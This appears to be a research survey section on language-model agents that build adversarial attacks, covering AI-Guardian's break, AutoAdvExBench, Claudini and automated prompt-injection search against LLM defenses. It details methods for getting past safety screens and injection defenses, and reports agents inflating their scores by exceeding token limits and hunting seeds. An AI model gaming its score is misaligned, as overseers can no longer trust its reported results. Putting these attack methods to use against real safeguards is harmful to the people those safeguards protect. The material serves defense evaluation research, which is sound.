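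AttackBench tests attacks before anyone uses them on a new defense. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to rank existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions, by how close each comes to the optimal result. The ranking can help a tester avoid a faulty library. But an attack that ranks well on other models may not work properly against a new defense, so the tester still has to check it on that defense.

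## Language-model agents as attack designers

When a test warns that an attack is too weak, someone still has to find the cause and write a better attack. A language-model agent can attempt both. The agent is a language model that runs code, receives the output and chooses its next action, often for many rounds without human help. A³ can only combine components from its list, but an agent can rewrite the defense's code or write a loss that no tool contains. For example, it could replace EMPIR's vote with an average, or add a detector's score to the loss.

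*AutoRISE* (2026) is a tool for attacking language models in which an agent edits one Python file that contains the entire attack. A separate program runs the attack for a fixed time, and the score determines whether the edit is kept. The search space is every program that fits in the file. This is too large for random trials to succeed, so the result depends on the agent's prior knowledge of attacks.

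### GPT-4 as the programmer

An early experiment automated only the programming. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, chose the attacks himself and had GPT-4 write all the code. AI-Guardian, a defense from a leading security conference, relies on three secrets: a mask $M$, a pattern $Z$ and a permutation $P$ of the class labels. The mask and pattern define a transformation that overwrites part of the image,

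$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M)\cdot Z .$$

The designers trained a network $f$ to give the correct label on ordinary images and the permuted label on transformed ones. The defended model transforms each input, applies $f$, and then undoes the permutation, $g(x) = P^{-1}(f(t(x)))$. An attacker has full access to $f$ but sees only the class scores of $g$. Images that fool $f$ should not fool $g$.

Carlini's attack recovered the secrets one at a time:

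1. **Mask.** Query $g$ with a black image, then with images that differ from it in one pixel. If the scores don't change, the defense is overwriting that pixel. For a 28-by-28 digit image this takes 785 queries.
2. **Permutation.** For each pair of classes, take ten gradient steps on $f$ toward a change that turns one class into the other. The easiest target is the permuted label, because training taught $f$ to switch to it when the pattern appears.
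3. **Pattern.** Guess a pattern and adjust it by gradient descent until $f$, with the guessed transformation, reproduces the scores of $g$. This can reuse the queries from the first step.

The attacker has a complete copy of the defended model and can compute its gradients. On the designers' own MNIST models, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, 92% of attacks produced the chosen wrong label and accuracy fell to 0%. Carlini describes this as a drop in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% apparently refers to attacks that did not produce the chosen label.

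Carlini suspected AI-Guardian from the start because its designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, twice the range of pixel values. He also came up with the ideas for the attack, including some that failed. He first tried to recover the pattern without knowing the permutation. GPT-4 implemented this attack correctly, but the approach could not work.

GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it did in more complicated algorithms, and it repeated them after being corrected. When an instruction was unclear, it wrote code for something else instead of asking for clarification. Carlini had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself. Still, A³ could not have built this attack, because it cannot use the result of one attack in the next. Its query-based attacks could only have tried to fool $g$ directly.

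### AutoAdvExBench

Two years later, Carlini and colleagues studied whether language-model agents could design attacks without human help. To build the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, they started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. This left 46 papers with 51 implementations, since some papers had more than one. They added 24 short, readable implementations of published defenses from a self-study course.

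For each defense, the agent may use the paper, the code, a correct implementation of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on unaltered images. The benchmark sets no limit on time or computing.

Simply asking a model for an attack broke no defense, even with eight attempts, and 30 rounds of debugging broke at most three. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages. The agent first makes the defense run as a function from an image to class probabilities (the forward pass), then makes that function differentiable. It next tries a single gradient step (FGSM), to test whether the gradient is useful, and finally extends this to PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each agent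 got through each stage, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single step | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Returning the images unaltered would give an average of 85.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real code, breaking 11 of 51 implementations, but it broke only 13 of the 24 teaching versions, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on real code is uncertain because the paper reports both 6 of 51 and 9 of 51. The headline figure of 13% matches neither exactly but is closer to 6 of 51.

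#### Where the agents got stuck

Twenty of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came before it had a working forward pass. Many defenses alter the image with complicated Python code that is hard to rewrite as operations on whole arrays. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct version but discarded it because the outputs didn't match exactly. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

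These are software problems that A³ avoids because a person has to give it a working model. The later failures are closer to what A³ automates. The agent failed on nine more defenses because it found no differentiable replacement for some step, and on another nine because the gradient was useless. In one of these cases, the gradient the agent had written for a non-differentiable step returned only the sum of the pixel values. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right repair. A³ at least tries its three stand-ins and measures which works best.

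The models that reason at length before acting did worse than the others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when o3-mini gave it advice after every five actions. In early experiments, giving the agents the defense's paper didn't help, because they usually got stuck before the description would have been useful.

The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Attacking all 75 defenses apparently took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes each. A³'s most successful search on k-Winners-Take-All took 64 hours for one model, including the attack.

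#### Agents, tools and experts on the same defenses

Carlini and colleagues also list the accuracy each agent reached on each defense, so some of these figures can stand beside those of experts and tools:

| Defense | No attack | Best agent | Experts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% (expert), 18.50% (AutoAttack) |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% (expert) |
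| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% (expert) |
| Adversarial training with perturbed weights | 85.9% | 61.1% | 60.04% (AutoAttack), 60.01% (A³) |
| Anti-Adversary | 84.9% | 65.3% | 63.7% (expert) |
| Error Correcting Codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% (expert) |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% (expert), 3.07% (A³) |
| EMPIR | 73.9% | 73.7% | 1.5% (expert) |
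| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 94.0% | No result | Under 0.5% (expert), 0.00% (AutoAttack) |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | No result | 46.84% (expert) |

The comparison is rough because the networks often differ. The k-Winners-Take-All network, for instance, is more accurate on unaltered images than the one Croce and Hein attacked. The agents' figures also have standard errors of up to about 1.5 points, since they come from 1,000 images. Even so, 2.0% is far below AutoAttack's figure, and GPT-4o and o1 both reached about 10%. An agent can therefore get a strong result on a defense that hides its gradients, at least when the code runs.

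The benchmark's success rate also understates how well the agents did. On the network with perturbed weights, an agent came within about a point of the results of AutoAttack and A³ on a similar network. The benchmark counts this as a failure because accuracy stayed above 43%, half its original value, but the network is robust and no known attack would push accuracy below that threshold. The same holds for Anti-Adversary, whose base model is robust. Even Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure would narrowly miss the threshold. Nobody could score 51 out of 51 on this benchmark, so the agents' 21% success rate doesn't mean that experts would have broken the other 79%.

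Other failures were real. AutoAttack with its standard settings reduces the robust accuracy of Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy to zero, yet no agent produced a result for that defense. The agents also made little or no progress on Error Correcting Codes and EMPIR, which Tramèr and colleagues broke with fairly simple changes.

No AutoAttack or A³ results have been published for those two defenses or for Mixup Inference, so the agents' results provide automated measurements that were missing. An agent reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 1.9% on one implementation of Mixup Inference and from 90.0% to 32.5% on another. The experts' 43.9% was for an adversarially trained network, which was probably a harder target.

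### Published breaks in the training data

An agent might recall an attack instead of designing one, because experts had already published attacks on many of the benchmark's defenses and language models train on much of the internet. Together, the agents broke 14 real implementations. At least seven of these belong to defenses with published breaks: k-Winners-Take-All, self-supervised purification, three implementations of Mixup Inference and two versions of Sabre.

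Carlini and colleagues doubted that this contamination mattered much, because the agents' success rates were low and putting the paper that describes the attack into the agent's input did not significantly improve them. The low success rates are weak evidence, since recall could still explain many of the few successes. The test with the paper is better evidence, but the agents often couldn't get the code to run, and a more capable agent might make good use of the same paper.

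The agents failed on EMPIR and Error Correcting Codes even though breaks of both defenses had been published. The website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists the agents' logs by defense and model, so readers can check whether the agents recalled published attacks.

Contamination makes it harder to predict how an agent would do on a new defense. It doesn't affect the robust accuracy of an old defense, since a recalled attack counts as much as a new one. A better test of the agent would use defenses published after the model's training data ends, and Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with them.

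### Results since March 2025

The figures above come from the first version of the paper, and agents improved within months. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the teaching ones. All agents together broke 37% and 87%, so other agents broke some defenses that Opus 4 did not. Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the teaching versions but more than twice as successful on real code. A benchmark with only the teaching versions would have missed most of that progress.

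It is unclear whether anyone has published results on this benchmark for the models of 2026. Those models are much better than earlier ones at a related task, turning flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Claude Mythos Preview a step change over earlier models. In *ExploitGym* (2026), with standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 such tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, in at most two hours per task.

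Attacking software doesn't require finding a good loss or averaging gradients, so these results can't be converted into a success rate on image defenses. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came from being unable to get old or complicated code to run. Current agents should fail at this much less often, so the 2025 figures probably understate what they can do.

### Agents that improve the algorithm

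*Claudini* removes the software problem by giving the agent working models, a script that scores attacks under a fixed computing budget, and code and results for 33 existing methods. The agent's task is to write a better optimization algorithm for attacking language models. Such an algorithm searches for a short string of tokens (pieces of text) that makes the model produce a chosen output. Its loss is low when the model assigns that output a high probability. In each round, the agent studies earlier results, writes a new algorithm, runs it, and uses the score to plan the next attempt.

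In one experiment, the agent developed its attack using a single harmful request to a model that screens requests for safety. On 40 other requests, the agent's best method got past the screen 32 times, compared with 19 for the best existing method. A second, independent run produced a method that succeeded 30 times, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky search.

The more informative experiment compared the agent with ordinary tuning. A Bayesian search tuned the settings of the 25 best existing methods, with 100 trials for each, much as A³ tunes its attacks. The targets were random strings of tokens, which ruled out tricks that depend on meaning. Tuning the existing methods lowered the training loss to 1.70, while Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 0.12. The tuned methods also overfitted, while the agent's improvements carried over to new targets.

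The best of these algorithms also succeeded on a task the agents had never seen, which was to attack a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input data. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 41 for the best of the tuned methods.

#### How much came from earlier methods

The agents depended heavily on the library. When they started with only one standard method, they did much worse, even though they still had internet access:

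| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 methods and their results | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| One standard method | 2.12 | 6.03 |

Without the library, neither agent matched the 1.70 achieved by just tuning existing methods. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had.

Even with the library, the agents made most of their progress by merging existing methods and tuning the result. One merged algorithm led to 46 variants that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again, such as randomly replacing some tokens. *Claudini* attributes this partly to the setup, which required a complete attack run to test each idea, whereas a person can quickly test part of one. The experts who broke the thirteen defenses in 2020 also did so by recombining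 known techniques, though they concluded that no tool could automate such attacks.

Some agents also improved the score without improving the attack. After about 95 rounds, the agent in one run began to lengthen the token string beyond its limit, search for lucky random seeds and start from earlier solutions. The training loss fell sharply, but the attack got no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could place the target string in the attack's starting point, which was allowed but produced no useful algorithm. *Claudini* excludes that result from its main comparison.

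### Automated search and human red-teamers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses that protect language models from harmful requests or hidden instructions. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. For some of these defenses, they also compared an automated search with human attackers. The comparison covers 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense, and all involve instructions hidden in data the model processes.

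The automated attack keeps a pool of candidate texts. One language model proposes changes to them, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the search continues for up to 800 queries. The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. They didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
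|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The participants' 100% success rate counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded, so it combines many attackers just as attack bundling combines many attacks. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped a lot because the results varied so much. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The search did better than two of them, and the third beat it by about two scenarios. Participants also didn't spend equal effort on each scenario.

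The comparison therefore shows that a large group of people found attacks that one automated run missed, not that a typical skilled person beats the search. Pooling helps automated attackers too. In the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, three language models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

Newer automated attacks are stronger but still unreliable. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares its attack with four earlier ones, giving each the same number of trials. Its attack succeeded 52.4% of the time on an undefended system, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier attack, and was the strongest or tied for strongest against every defense but one. But *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense, tried the AutoDojo attack with a different model and found that it barely improved on the benchmark's original attacks. *APEX* left the result out because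 the attack put too little pressure on the defense.

### What carries over to image classifiers

The comparison with human red-teamers applies least well to image defenses. The red-teamers wrote the adversarial text themselves. Nobody does this with images, because a program can choose 3,072 small pixel changes far better than a person can. An expert on image defenses writes that program, so the expert's code is the closest counterpart to an agent's work. Nasr and colleagues likewise report that gradient attacks on images are reliable and take little compute, while those on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, partly because text can't change by a small amount.

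*Claudini*'s result on recombination should carry over better, since image attacks have a large library of losses, stand-ins and optimizers, and Yao and colleagues found that tuning mattered most in A³'s search. But *Claudini* looks for one algorithm that works on many models, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for one particular defense. *Claudini*'s hardest target was a specially trained model with no detector or purifier around it. The most similar image defenses are adversarially trained networks, on which standard attacks already do about as well as experts.

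What counts as cheating is also different for images. In *Claudini*, trying many random seeds improved the training score without improving the algorithm. Against a deterministic image classifier, an attacker is allowed to try any number of seeds and keep whatever works for each image. The evaluator only has to check the budget and run the real defense on the returned images, using code that the agent can't change. If the defense is randomized, the evaluator also has to score the images on fresh random draws.

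*Claudini* proposes that surviving attacks by such agents should be the minimum requirement for any new defense. This would be a useful requirement for image defenses, but only if the agent has first shown that it can run the defense and compute useful gradients. AutoAdvExBench's agents failed to break DiffPure because they never produced an attack on it, so reporting only that no agent had succeeded would have made DiffPure look far stronger than it is.
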